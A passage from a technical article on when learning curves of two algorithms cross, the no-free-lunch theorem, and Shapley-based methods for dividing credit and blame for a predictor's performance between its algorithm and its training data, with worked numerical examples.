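With 10,000 examples, a developer would measure a 4.9-point advantage for the flexible algorithm on a held-out test set, but in the new domain the same predictor is 1.1 points worse than the other algorithm's. With a million examples, the flexible algorithm is ahead by 6.8 points on the test set and by 0.8 points in the new domain.

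Only the difference between the two penalties affects the crossing. If the flexible algorithm's penalty is larger by $\Delta$, the curves cross at

$$n = \left(\frac{2.1}{0.07 - \Delta}\right)^2.$$

With an extra penalty of 0.03, the flexible algorithm still overtakes the simple one at about 2,800 examples, but with an extra penalty of 0.069 it needs 4.4 million. At 0.07 or more it never overtakes, because its floor in the new domain is no lower than the simple one's. A shift can also favour the flexible algorithm. If its penalty were 0.03 smaller than the simple one's, it would overtake at 441 examples.

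The example treats the penalties as constants, which suits some causes of the fall better than others. More examples from the same source will not stop a predictor from relying on a spurious feature, but they do help when the training data has too few examples of some types of case. Suppose every deployment case belongs to a type that makes up a tenth of the training data, the other nine tenths don't help with that type, and the formulas without penalties hold for it. Each algorithm then has only $n/10$ useful examples, so the crossing moves to 9,000 but cannot disappear.

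### Naive Bayes and logistic regression

*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) gave a theoretical account of such a crossing for two old and popular algorithms, naive Bayes and logistic regression. Naive Bayes counts how often each feature occurs with each label, then combines the counts as if the features were independent given the label. In a spam filter, for example, it treats "free" and "winner" as two separate pieces of evidence even if they nearly always occur together. Logistic regression fits a weight for each feature directly to the labels, without modeling how the features are distributed.

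In their setting, both algorithms return linear classifiers, but they can approach different ones as the data grow. The version of logistic regression that Ng and Jordan analyse approaches the best linear classifier. Naive Bayes approaches the one that would be right if the features were independent, so its error with unlimited data is at least as high.

With $d$ features, the standard bound puts logistic regression within

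$$O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}\log\frac{n}{d}}\right)$$

of its floor with high probability, so the number of examples it needs is at most proportional to $d$. Naive Bayes may need only about $\log d$. The chance that any one of its estimated frequencies is off by more than a fixed amount falls exponentially as $n$ grows. There are $2d$ of these frequencies, and the chance that at least one is off is at most the sum of their separate chances. To keep that sum small while $d$ grows, $n$ has to grow only as $\log d$. Going from 100 features to 10,000 multiplies $d$ by a hundred but only doubles its logarithm.

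However, accurate frequencies do not guarantee accurate predictions. Naive Bayes adds up one term per feature and predicts according to the sign of the total, so small errors in many terms could flip the prediction for a case whose total is near zero. The $\log d$ result therefore also requires that few cases have totals near zero. Ng and Jordan show that this holds when most features carry some information about the label and the independence assumption is true, which they admit is unrealistic. Their bound for logistic regression is only an upper bound, so logistic regression may learn much faster on a particular problem. The theory shows that two regimes can exist but does not establish how often they do.

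Ng and Jordan tested this on 15 small datasets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), averaging each curve over 1,000 random splits. Viering and Loog count crossings on 7 of the 15. Ng and Jordan note that the datasets where logistic regression failed to catch up were mostly very small, and they suspect that it would have caught up with more data. This is plausible, since some of their curves end before 100 examples, but it also makes the prediction hard to refute, because a missing crossing can always be blamed on too little data.

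### Decision trees and logistic regression

Learning curves are better evidence when they extend to larger training sets. *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression* (Perlich, Provost and Simonoff, 2003) compares logistic regression with decision trees, which sort cases by a sequence of questions about their features. Trees are more flexible because they can keep adding questions as the data grow, while logistic regression has a fixed number of weights. The comparison used 36 datasets with two labels each, and the largest allowed training sets of 1.2 million examples.

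| Result as the training set grows | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Trees overtake logistic regression | 11 |
| Logistic regression overtakes trees | 4 |
| Trees lead at every size | 9 |
| Logistic regression leads at every size | 5 |
| No clear winner at the largest size | 6 |
| Result depends on the performance measure | 1 |

The curves crossed in 15 of the 36 datasets (counts tallied from the paper's table of results). On a dataset of patents, logistic regression led until the training set had more than 100,000 examples, when the trees overtook it. A researcher with 50,000 patents, an unusually large dataset at the time, would have picked logistic regression, even though the trees did better on the full dataset.

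Perlich and colleagues also worked out how far the choice of training-set sizes could bias a comparison of the same algorithms on the same tasks. With the size for each dataset that most favours trees, trees are more accurate than logistic regression on 22 datasets, tie on 13 and lose on 1. With the sizes that most favour logistic regression, trees win on 8, tie on 14 and lose on 14.

This may partly explain why Lim, Loh and Shih (2000) had found that logistic regression beat C4.5, a standard tree algorithm, on average over 32 datasets. Their training sets averaged 900 examples, while those at the end of Perlich and colleagues' curves averaged 60,000. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Perlich and colleagues also strengthened the trees by averaging many of them.

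The four datasets where logistic regression overtook trees as the data grew are exceptions to the simple account that more data favors flexible algorithms. Perlich and colleagues attribute them to noise. When the features are only weakly related to the label, a tree's long search for good questions turns up patterns that are due to chance. They measured how separable the labels were by the best AUC that any method reached. Excluding three very easy datasets, on which every method was almost perfect, trees were more accurate at the largest size on all but two of the datasets where that AUC was at least 0.85. Where it was 0.8 or less and the methods didn't tie, logistic regression usually won. Three of the four datasets where it overtook trees were in this noisy group. The patent dataset was also noisy by this measure, but trees eventually won there, so noise may sometimes only delay the point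 at which trees overtake logistic regression.

Where two algorithms cross also depends on the measure of performance. On census data about income, the trees became more accurate than logistic regression at around 10,000 examples but still had a lower AUC at nearly 40,000. Combining the algorithms can avoid the need to choose between them. On data about Californian housing, a tree that received the logistic regression's output as an extra feature did about as well as the better algorithm at every size, and clearly better than either near the crossing.

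### Curves that do not cross

Some researchers have reported that crossings are rare. Kohavi (1996) compared naive Bayes with C4.5 on nine UCI datasets. One algorithm led at every size on eight of them, and he concluded that in most cases even much more data would not change the order. Perlich and colleagues' results cast doubt on that extrapolation, since the patent curves crossed at a size far beyond most datasets of the 1990s. Viering and Loog also mention a claim that deep networks' curves don't cross, but add that there may be exceptions that nobody yet understands.

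According to Viering and Loog's review, Hestness and colleagues found that the error of deep networks falls roughly as a power law, $a\,n^{-b}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The exponent $b$ depended mostly on the domain, such as translation or speech recognition, while the architecture and the optimiser mostly changed the factor $a$. Two deep networks might therefore keep their order as the amount of data grows, because curves with the same exponent and different factors never cross. If the exponents are equal, an algorithm with a 10% lower factor makes 10% fewer errors at every dataset size.

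If an algorithm cuts the error rate by 10% at every dataset size, its advantage in percentage points still shrinks as data grows, because 10% of a small error rate is less than 10% of a large one. But the baseline always needs $(1/0.9)^{1/b}$ times as many examples to match it, where $b$ is the exponent of the power law by which error falls with data. Hestness and colleagues found exponents from 0.07 to 0.35. The formula gives a factor of 4.5 for the lowest exponent and 1.35 for the highest, so the same proportional improvement replaces far more data in domains where error falls slowly.

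Viering and Loog are wary of these fits. Hestness and colleagues did not compare the power law with other formulas, and the pattern appeared only after they carefully tuned the networks at each size. The pattern is also not universal, since the advantage of transformers over LSTMs, an older kind of language model, seems to grow with scale.

All of these arguments assume that more data helps. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, report that most learning curves improve steadily, with diminishing returns. The exceptions occur mainly in deep learning, where the error sometimes rises before it falls again. If one of two algorithms' curves has such a bump, the curves can cross more than once, so finding one crossing doesn't settle which algorithm is better with more data. Comparing algorithms only after both curves have flattened would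 help, but in Perlich and colleagues' data the trees' AUC was still rising at the largest size on almost every dataset. Averaging each algorithm's performance over all sizes doesn't solve the problem either, because it hides the crossing.

### A billion words

If every algorithm's learning curve is still steep, adding data may help more than changing the algorithm. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, made this argument to language researchers. They were trying to improve a grammar checker, and before working on new algorithms they tested the effect of more text on existing ones. The task was to choose between words that writers often confuse, such as "then" and "than", given the surrounding words. Labels were free because well-edited text already contains the right word.

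Banko and Brill trained four algorithms on up to a billion words, at a time when researchers compared algorithms for most language tasks on a million words or less. The algorithms' average accuracy over ten sets of confusable words rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in training text, and it had not levelled off at a billion words. Banko and Brill suggested that the field reconsider how it divided its time and money between developing algorithms and collecting text.

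Combining the algorithms also became less useful as the data grew. With a million words of training data, when one algorithm was wrong, another was right 26% of the time. With a billion words, this fell to 16%. Letting three algorithms vote improved accuracy with small training sets but lowered it with the largest ones.

These learning curves measure accuracy across a change of source, though Banko and Brill do not present them that way. The test text was a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, and the training text contained nothing from that newspaper, so the gains from more training text carried over to a new source. The shift was probably mild, because the training text was a broad mix that included other news articles. Measuring how much the shift reduced accuracy would require a second test set from the training sources.

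The benefit of extra data also depended on whether it was labelled correctly. Training on a million correctly labelled words gave an accuracy of 96.2% at choosing between "then" and "than". Adding text that the classifiers had labelled themselves raised this to 97.2% at around a hundred million words, but accuracy had dropped to 95.9% by five hundred million. A billion correctly labelled words gave 98.8%. Banko and Brill wanted people to reconsider the trade-off between developing algorithms and collecting data, but their experiment measured only how much four existing algorithms improved with more text. It did not measure how much accuracy would have improved if the same effort had gone into new algorithms.

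### When the text runs out

Developers of language models are now running short of good new text but not of computing power, so they can train on the same text several times. Mohr and van Rijn distinguish two kinds of learning curve. One shows performance as the number of distinct examples grows, and the other shows it as training continues on a fixed set. Two algorithms' curves can cross in the second case as well.

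Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens. Developers have usually trained autoregressive models on each text only once. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) cites work by Muennighoff and colleagues in which up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text. It then compares the two kinds of model over more passes. The diffusion models gained more from repetition and overtook the autoregressive ones once the training compute passed a threshold.

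*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of diffusion's advantage when data are scarce and compute is plentiful to token dropout. Token dropout randomly hides input tokens, which prevents the model from seeing exactly the same text twice. When the researchers gave autoregressive models dropout and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, these models did as well as the diffusion models or better. The paper therefore disputes the natural interpretation that diffusion is the better algorithm under these conditions.

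If that holds up, the crossing was real, but the baseline was weak. Standard autoregressive training was developed when nobody repeated the text, so it had little protection against memorisation. The diffusion model's value came mostly from one component that could also be added to autoregressive training. The diffusion model still has an advantage for a developer who will not change the autoregressive recipe, but that advantage may be close to zero for anyone else.

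### Method rankings in survival analysis

Rankings still change with dataset size in comparisons of recent methods on tabular data. Survival analysis predicts the time until an event, such as death or machine failure, from records in which the event has often not happened yet. The standard method, the Cox model, dates from 1972, and earlier comparisons had mostly concluded that no modern method consistently beats it. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (Dening, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 methods on 49 datasets with between 26 and 100,000 observations.

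DeepHit, a neural network, ranked near the bottom on datasets with fewer than 5,000 observations and first on the larger ones. Dening and colleagues recommend a Cox model with penalties on its weights as a default for small and medium datasets. On large datasets, DeepHit and two other flexible methods consistently did better than the Cox models. The older consensus was correct for the mostly small datasets it was based on.

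The survival comparison is weaker evidence about size than Perlich and colleagues' curves, because its large and small datasets also differ in subject and features. Perlich and colleagues took small and large training sets from the same dataset, so only the size changed. Dening and colleagues fitted a statistical model that adjusts for the number of features and some other differences, and still found that the flexible methods gained more from size. A method that ran out of time or memory on a large dataset also automatically got the worst rank there, which improved the ranks of the methods that finished. The main findings stayed the same when the researchers repeated their analysis using only datasets that every method completed.

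The number of features mattered as well as the number of observations. Several of the neural networks gave less accurate probabilities as the number of features grew, as one would expect if extra features raise the estimation error of a flexible method. So one can't assume that the threshold of 5,000 observations applies to other problems.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

People sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, as proof that no learning algorithm is really better than another. In its simplest form, there is a finite set of possible inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1, and we test an algorithm only on inputs that were not in its training set. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all possible ways to label the inputs, and let $\mathrm{err}_f(A)$ be the algorithm's error rate on the unseen inputs when $f$ is the true labelling. Then for every algorithm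 $A$,

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|}\sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathrm{err}_f(A) = \frac{1}{2}.$$

To see why, suppose there are ten inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and the training set contains six of them. There are 16 ways to label the other four, all consistent with the training data. Each unseen input is labelled 0 in 8 of these and 1 in the other 8, so any prediction for it is right in exactly half. The same holds for any other training labels, so an algorithm's accuracy on unseen inputs, averaged over all labellings, is one half. If one algorithm is more accurate than another on some labellings, it must be less accurate by the same total amount on others.

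The popular reading of the theorem is wrong because the theorem gives every labelling equal weight, which means that the labels of known cases carry no information about new ones. An X-ray that differs from a known one by a single pixel would be as likely as not to have the opposite diagnosis. Every learning curve would be flat at 50%, and neither more data nor a better algorithm would help. Banko and Brill's curves rose all the way to a billion words, so the equal-weight assumption clearly did not hold for their problem.

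In real problems, some labellings are more likely than others, because similar inputs tend to have similar labels and often only a few features matter. An algorithm that exploits these regularities can do better on nearly every problem people have, while doing worse on random-looking labellings that nobody will need to learn. The theorem is therefore compatible with trees beating logistic regression at every training-set size on nine of Perlich and colleagues' datasets. It rules out only the claim that one algorithm is better than another without any assumption about the problem.

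Viering and Loog describe a theorem by Bousquet and colleagues for problems in which some predictor in a given class makes no errors. Depending on the class, the best possible learning curve falls exponentially, falls as a power law, or can be arbitrarily slow. The slow case includes classes that contain every possible predictor. Someone who expects a very flexible algorithm to overtake a simple one therefore can't say in advance how many examples it will need without assuming something about the problem.

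## Dividing credit and blame between algorithm and data

A predictor's accuracy depends on both its algorithm and its training data, so when it fails in a new domain, people can disagree about which to blame. Yona and colleagues begin with a 2020 dispute about an algorithm that reconstructs sharp portraits from pixelated ones. Given a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a portrait of a white man. Some critics blamed the training photographs, which did not represent white and non-white people equally. Others replied that no dataset is perfectly balanced and that a different learning objective would have worked far better.

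A conference poster by Yona, Ghorbani and Zou describes the same disagreement about software that detects smiles. One side blames the data because dark-skinned faces are scarce in the training set, while the other blames the algorithm because a tailored one would do better. Both sides could be right, because adding more of these faces or tailoring the algorithm would each have prevented the failure.

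A data-centred account divides the whole performance $v_A(D)$ among the training examples and gives the algorithm $A$ no credit. An algorithm-centred account credits $A$ with the whole gap $v_A(D) - v_B(D)$ over the baseline $B$, however much that gap depends on $D$. Yona and colleagues used the Shapley value to define a division between these extremes.

### The Shapley value and Data Shapley

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide a reward that several players earn together. The players join one at a time in a random order, and each gets credit for the change in the reward at the moment of joining. A player's Shapley value is the average of this credit over all orders, the same averaging that split a fall in accuracy between two causes. If $v(S)$ is the reward that a group $S$ of the $n$ players can earn, player $i$ gets

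$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) applied the Shapley value to machine learning under the name Data Shapley. The players are the training examples, and $v(S)$ is the test performance of a predictor trained on $S$ alone. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) made a similar proposal in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*.

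A simpler method, leave-one-out, values an example by how much performance drops when only that example is missing. But if the data contain two copies of an informative example, leave-one-out can give both a value of zero, because either copy can replace the other. The Shapley value splits the credit between them.

Ghorbani and Zou show that, up to a constant factor, only the Shapley formula meets three conditions. The conditions are that an example that never changes performance gets a value of zero, two examples that always have the same effect get the same value, and when a performance measure is the sum of two others, an example's value under it is the sum of its values under those two.

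If the test data come from the deployment distribution, the values measure what each example is worth there. Ghorbani and Zou collected 1,155 pictures of skin lesions from a web search and scored them against pictures that experts had taken and labelled. After they deleted the examples with negative values and weighted the rest by value, accuracy on 400 other expert pictures rose from 29.6% to 37.8%. But the method needs labelled cases from the deployment domain, and a developer who has those could also train on them.

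Ghorbani and Zou stress that an example's value depends on the algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training set, and they do not propose paying people exactly their data's Shapley value. Data Shapley still centres on data, because it divides all of $v_A(D)$ among the training examples.

### Adding the algorithm as a player

In Extended Shapley, the method of Yona and colleagues, the algorithm $A$ joins the game as one more player. Until $A$ arrives, the examples train the baseline $B$. Once $A$ has arrived, they train $A$ instead. Yona and colleagues prove that only one way of assigning values satisfies these five axioms:

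- **Null player.** An example that never changes the performance of either algorithm gets zero. If $A$ performs exactly like $B$ on every subset of the data, $A$ gets zero.
- **Linearity.** If performance is the sum of two measures, each value is the sum of the values under the two measures.
- **Efficiency.** The values of $A$ and all the examples add up to $v_A(D)$.
- **Symmetry.** Two examples that always have the same effect, under both algorithms, get the same value.
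- **Equitability.** If giving $B$ one particular extra example always has the same effect as replacing $B$ with $A$, that example and $A$ get the same value.

The value of the algorithm is then

$$\varphi_A = \sum_{S \subseteq D} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|)!}{(n+1)!}\bigl[v_A(S) - v_B(S)\bigr].$$

In a random order of $n+1$ players, $A$ is equally likely to be in any position, so the number of examples ahead of it is equally likely to be any number from 0 to $n$. The value in this formula is therefore the average of $v_A(S) - v_B(S)$ when we draw a size uniformly and then draw a random subset $S$ of that size. On a plot of the two learning curves, it is the area between them divided by the range of sizes.

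This invented example has three players: $A$, the records of one hospital, and the records of another. The entries are accuracies in per cent, and by convention the score is zero when there is no training data.

| Training data | $B$ | $A$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital 1 | 60 | 57 | −3 |
| Hospital 2 | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| Both | 70 | 79 | 9 |

The average gap is 0 with no hospitals, −1.5 with one and 9 with both, so $\varphi_A = (0 - 1.5 + 9)/3 = 2.5$. Extended Shapley assigns the other 6.5 of the 9 points to the hospitals, because $A$ is ahead only when it has both hospitals' records. An algorithm-centred account would credit $A$ with all 9. Working through the six orders gives values of 34.5 for hospital 1 and 42 for hospital 2, and the three values add up to 79.

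### Equal accuracy and unequal value

Two algorithms can have the same accuracy on the full dataset and still get different values. Yona and colleagues first showed this with points between 0 and 1, a range they divided into intervals with alternating labels. The algorithm was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new point the majority label among its $k$ closest training points. The baseline always predicted the same label and so was right half the time.

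With 300 training points and $k = 3$, accuracy was the same whether the line had 2, 4, 8 or 16 intervals. The algorithm's value fell as the number of intervals rose, because it needed more points to reach that accuracy. With 8 intervals, the final accuracies for $k = 1$, 3 and 5 were also equal, but $k = 1$ had the highest value, because when there are few training points, the third-nearest or fifth-nearest point is often in an interval with the other label.

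They then compared a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with logistic regression on data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Both algorithms predicted whether a person would later be diagnosed with cancer, using a training set of 1,000 people for each type. They nearly tied on lung cancer, at 63.1% and 63.2%, but the forest did worse on ovarian cancer, at 69.0% against 71.9%. The forest still had a positive value in both cases, with logistic regression as the baseline, because it did better when trained on fewer people.

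Yona and colleagues infer that the training data deserve some of the credit for logistic regression's good final accuracy. This fairly describes the curves, which cross for ovarian cancer. But a hospital that has all 1,000 records and wants to predict ovarian cancer should choose logistic regression, and the forest's positive value would mislead it.

### Blame for a disparity between groups

Yona and colleagues also applied the method to unfairness. They trained logistic regression to tell men from women on 1,000 photographs, of which 21% showed women and 5% showed black people. They tested the model on 800 photographs from a collection that represented sexes and skin colours equally. The model was 94% accurate overall but 22.9 percentage points more accurate on white men than on black women. They measured performance as 100 minus this gap, and the method attributed 22.1 of the 22.9 points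 to the algorithm and the rest to the data.

This result depends heavily on the baseline, a perfectly fair classifier that scored 100 however poorly it classified faces. A coin toss would meet this description, but the constant classifier that Yona and colleagues suggest as an example would not. A classifier that always answers "man" is right about every man and wrong about every woman, which is the largest possible gap in accuracy.

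Because the baseline scores 100 on every subset, the algorithm's share of the blame is its average disparity over training subsets of all sizes. The data's share is the final disparity minus that average, which is 0.8 points. So the data would get a large share only if the disparity grew as photographs were added. But the subsets are drawn at random from the same unbalanced collection, so on average they are as unbalanced as the whole. The calculation doesn't compare this training set with a balanced one, so it can't show how much of the disparity came from the imbalance.

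The algorithm also included a network pretrained on more than 200,000 other face images. Any bias from those images is attributed to the algorithm here, although others might reasonably attribute it to the data.

### A mislabelled group

Their example of distribution shift is simple enough to solve exactly. A fraction $p_g$ of the data points are green, and the rest are half yellow and half blue. The green points have one label in training and the opposite label in deployment. The baseline $B$ can separate the labels only with a straight line. $A$ can combine two lines, which lets it fit the green points' training labels.

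Yona and colleagues assume that if all three colours are in the training sample, $B$ finds a line that is right about every deployment case, while $A$ learns the wrong labels and is right about only $1 - p_g$. If any colour is missing, the two algorithms do equally well. Hence

$$\varphi_A = -p_g \times \Pr(S \text{ contains all three colours}),$$

where $S$ is the random subset in the definition of $\varphi_A$. Yona and colleagues plot this value for $p_g$ between 0 and 0.5. It is always less negative than the full gap of $-p_g$, and they take the difference as the data's share of the blame.

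How large the difference is depends on the number of points. The calculations in the rest of this example are new and use their assumptions with $p_g = 0.2$. A colour with $a$ points is missing from $S$ exactly when $A$ comes ahead of all $a$ of them in the random order, which has probability $1/(a+1)$. With 2 green, 4 yellow and 4 blue points, the inclusion-exclusion rule gives

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{5}\right) + \left(\tfrac{1}{7} + \tfrac{1}{7} + \tfrac{1}{9}\right) - \tfrac{1}{11} = 0.573$$

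for the chance that all three colours are present, so $\varphi_A = -0.115$. The next table repeats this for larger samples with the same proportions. A point's share of the blame is the amount by which its value falls when $A$ joins a game that had only $B$.

| Points | Chance of all three colours | Value of $A$ | Blame on $A$ | Blame on green points | Blame on other points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
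| 10 | 0.573 | −0.115 | 57% | 26% | 17% |
| 100 | 0.939 | −0.188 | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | −0.199 | 99% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The algorithm's share rises from 57% to 99% even though the two distributions, the two algorithms and the final accuracies are the same in every row. This happens because there is only one $A$ but many green points. In a large sample, one green point can always replace another, so a single one hardly ever makes a difference, and all three colours are nearly always present by the time $A$ arrives. The correctly labelled points also get some of the blame, because $A$ does harm only when they are present.

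### Whether the dependence on size is a defect

The result is defensible as a description of the algorithm. $A$ harms accuracy only when it has enough data to learn the wrong labels. With ten points it often doesn't have enough, and with a thousand it almost always does. A value meant to compare $A$ with $B$ over a range of sample sizes should reflect this.

As a way of dividing blame, though, it has two problems. The first is that its answer for a large dataset is nearly the same as the algorithm-centred one that Yona and colleagues set out to replace. This happens beyond the example whenever the gap between two learning curves settles at some limit. The average gap over more and more dataset sizes then approaches the same limit, and the data's share of the gap shrinks towards zero.

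The shares also depend on what counts as a player. Ghorbani and Zou allow a player to be a whole data source, such as a hospital. If each colour comes from one source, there are three sources and one algorithm. The loss occurs only when all four are present, so each gets 25% of the blame. If the green points come from one supplier and all the others from another, the algorithm, the careless supplier and the careful supplier get a third each. The algorithm's share can thus be 25%, 33%, 57% or 94% for the same failure. Each number is correct for its set of players, but a court or an auditor told only "94%" would take it as a fact about the failure itself.

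This is partly due to the equitability axiom, which treats the algorithm like a single training example, however many examples there are. That is reasonable when replacing $B$ with $A$ has the same effect as adding an example, but harder to accept when the algorithm took a year to develop and each example is one of a million.

### The choice of test set

If we score the same game on the training distribution, the algorithm's value changes sign. $A$ then gets the green points right and $B$ gets them wrong, so $A$'s value is +0.115 with ten points and +0.188 with a hundred. An Extended Shapley value reported without its test distribution could therefore have the wrong sign for the domain that matters.

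Changing the test inputs can change the Data Shapley values of training examples even when the test labels stay the same. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added random noise to the features of the test examples and recomputed the values for a nearest-neighbour classifier. The values moved towards zero, and fewer were positive. Noise changes which training examples are closest to a test example, and this spreads the credit more thinly or makes positive and negative credits cancel.

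Shen and colleagues regard this as a weakness and propose a correction that brings the values back close to those for clean test data. The correction makes sense if only the test set is noisy, for example because someone added noise to protect privacy. If inputs in deployment are just as noisy, the uncorrected values are the relevant ones, because each training example's contribution on noisy inputs differs from its contribution on clean ones.

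### The baseline and the weights

*Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019) valued data and analysis together before Extended Shapley did. It describes a "composite game" between several data sellers and one analyst, in which neither side earns anything without the other. Its formula for the analyst's value is the same as $\varphi_A$ with a baseline that always scores zero.

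The choice of baseline greatly changes the value assigned to $A$. In the example with two hospitals, $A$ is worth 2.5 points over $B$, but in the composite game it is worth $(0 + 61.5 + 79)/3 = 46.8$ points, more than either hospital. The zero baseline suits a buyer who could not train any model without this analyst. That baseline gives $A$ far too much credit if standard software is free, as Yona and colleagues recognise when they treat $B$ as common knowledge.

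The weights on different training set sizes are also a choice. For UK Biobank, half of the weight goes to training sets of fewer than 500 people, although the developer has 1,000. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines a more general quantity, the average effect of adding an example to a subset drawn from any chosen distribution. The Shapley value is the special case in which one draws the size uniformly and then a random subset of that size. A developer who expects to have between 800 and 1,200 records could put all of the weight on sizes in that range.

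The Banzhaf value, a common alternative, makes every subset equally likely, so most of the weight falls on subsets of about half the data. In the mislabelled example with ten points, including each point with probability one half would raise the chance that all three colours are present from 0.573 to 0.659 and change the algorithm's value from −0.115 to −0.132. Banzhaf values lack efficiency, meaning that they need not add up to the total performance. This is a serious drawback when dividing a payment but a minor one when comparing two algorithms.

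Linearity is easiest to defend when performance is an average over test cases, as accuracy is. A training example's value is then the average of what it contributes to each case. This argument does not apply to the disparity in the face study, which is a difference between the best-served and worst-served groups rather than an average over cases. Ghorbani and Zou caution that their conditions may be undesirable in some settings.

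### The cost of retraining

An exact calculation requires measuring both algorithms' performance on every subset of the training data, which takes more than two billion training runs for just 30 examples. Ghorbani and Zou instead add the examples one by one in random order, retrain after each addition, and average the changes in performance over different orders. They stop early in an order once performance is close to that on the full dataset, and count the remaining changes as zero. Yona and colleagues extended this method to two algorithms and used it to compare five algorithms on 45,000 census records.

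For nearest-neighbour classifiers, *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* gives an exact formula that requires only sorting the training examples by their distance from each test case, with no retraining. Changing the weights can remove this advantage. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) proves that exact Banzhaf values are #P-hard to compute even for these classifiers, so probably no method is fast in every case, though the paper's own method is fast when $k$ is small.

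Estimating the algorithm's value alone takes much less compute than estimating the values of all the examples, because it is an average of one quantity. One can draw 100 random subsets, train both algorithms on each and average the gaps between them. If the gap has a standard deviation of 5 points across subsets (an invented figure), these 200 training runs estimate the value to within about one point with 95% confidence. This is feasible for logistic regression but not for a model that takes months to train.

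### Credit is not a guide to repair

Even exact shares of blame don't show how best to fix a system, because that depends on what each repair would cost and how much of the loss it would recover. In the mislabelled example with ten points, the algorithm gets 57% of the blame and the green points get 26%, yet replacing $A$ with $B$ would recover the entire loss of 20 points, and so would correcting the green labels. Deleting both green points would also recover all of it, but deleting only one would recover nothing.

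Harmful examples can even receive positive values. With the algorithm as a player, the green points have a combined value of +0.029 when there are ten of them and +0.072 when there are a hundred (calculated from the accuracies that Yona and colleagues assume). The values are positive because a predictor trained only on green points gives every case the same label, which is right 40% of the time, while an empty training set scores zero. A developer who deleted only the examples with negative values would keep the points that cause the whole problem. Ordinary Data Shapley for $A$ gives the green points a combined value of −0.027, so in this case adding the algorithm as a player makes the values less useful for cleaning the data.

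*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports a more general limit on what Data Shapley can do. Zou, who helped invent the method, is a co-author. The paper considers three clients who each hold training data, and a test set with equal shares of cases from sources X, Y and Z. In one situation, each client has data from a different source. In another, clients 1 and 2 both have data from X and Y, and client 3 has data from Z.

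| Clients whose data one uses | Accuracy if each has its own source | Accuracy if 1 and 2 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both situations. A buyer choosing two clients should avoid the pair 1 and 2 if they overlap, but can't tell from the values whether they do. Wang and colleagues prove that the same problem can arise with any two datasets and any set of Shapley values. Without restrictions on how performance depends on the data, no rule that uses only these values can guarantee a better choice between two datasets than guessing.

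The theorem concerns the worst case over all possible relations between data and performance, and real learning algorithms are more regular. Wang and colleagues also prove that Data Shapley selects the best subset when the data divide into good and bad examples, replacing a bad example with a good one never lowers performance, and the buyer wants exactly as many examples as there are good ones. This may be why the method is good at finding wrong labels. In a test by Ghorbani and Zou, 600 of 3,000 messages in a spam dataset had the wrong label, and Data Shapley gave these some of the lowest values.

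Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, confirmed that on ordinary datasets without added errors, Data Shapley sometimes selects worse training data than a random draw. They attribute this to scoring each example with a single number, which hides what the example is good for. The highest-valued examples may be near-duplicates or all belong to one class, in which case most of them add little once the first few are included.

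Their fix computes a separate Shapley value for each test case. It then selects training examples one at a time, giving less credit for helping with test cases that the examples already selected serve well. If clients 1 and 2 overlap, this rule picks one of them and then client 3 (calculated from the table above). In Tian and colleagues' main experiments, the method beat both Data Shapley and random selection at every size. The largest model tested was Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, so the results are not evidence about much larger models.

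Other researchers, instead of dividing credit, ask what would have happened without some part of training. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) study models trained in stages, such as general pretraining followed by fine-tuning on a narrower task. They define a stage's effect as the difference between the final model's performance and the performance it would have had without that stage's updates. To avoid retraining, they estimate how each update changed the later ones and add up the effects of all the updates in the stage. This approximation ignores interactions between updates.

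Zhang, Du and colleagues used the method to find the training stages in which image classifiers and toxic-text detectors had picked up spurious features. This is closer to what an engineer needs, because it narrows down where to intervene. But each stage involves both training data and optimiser settings such as the learning rate, so a developer who has found the harmful stage still has to test whether changing the data or the settings would fix the problem.

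## Whether an algorithm's advantage survives a change of domain

Most published comparisons of algorithms use test data from the training distribution $P$. They measure $v_A(D; P) - v_B(D; P)$, but someone who will use the predictor in a domain with distribution $Q$ needs to know $v_A(D; Q) - v_B(D; Q)$. Hand (2006) argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* that the first difference is often a poor guide to the second. He thought that complex new classifiers had only small advantages over simple old ones, and that these could easily disappear in real use.

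### Diminishing returns from complexity

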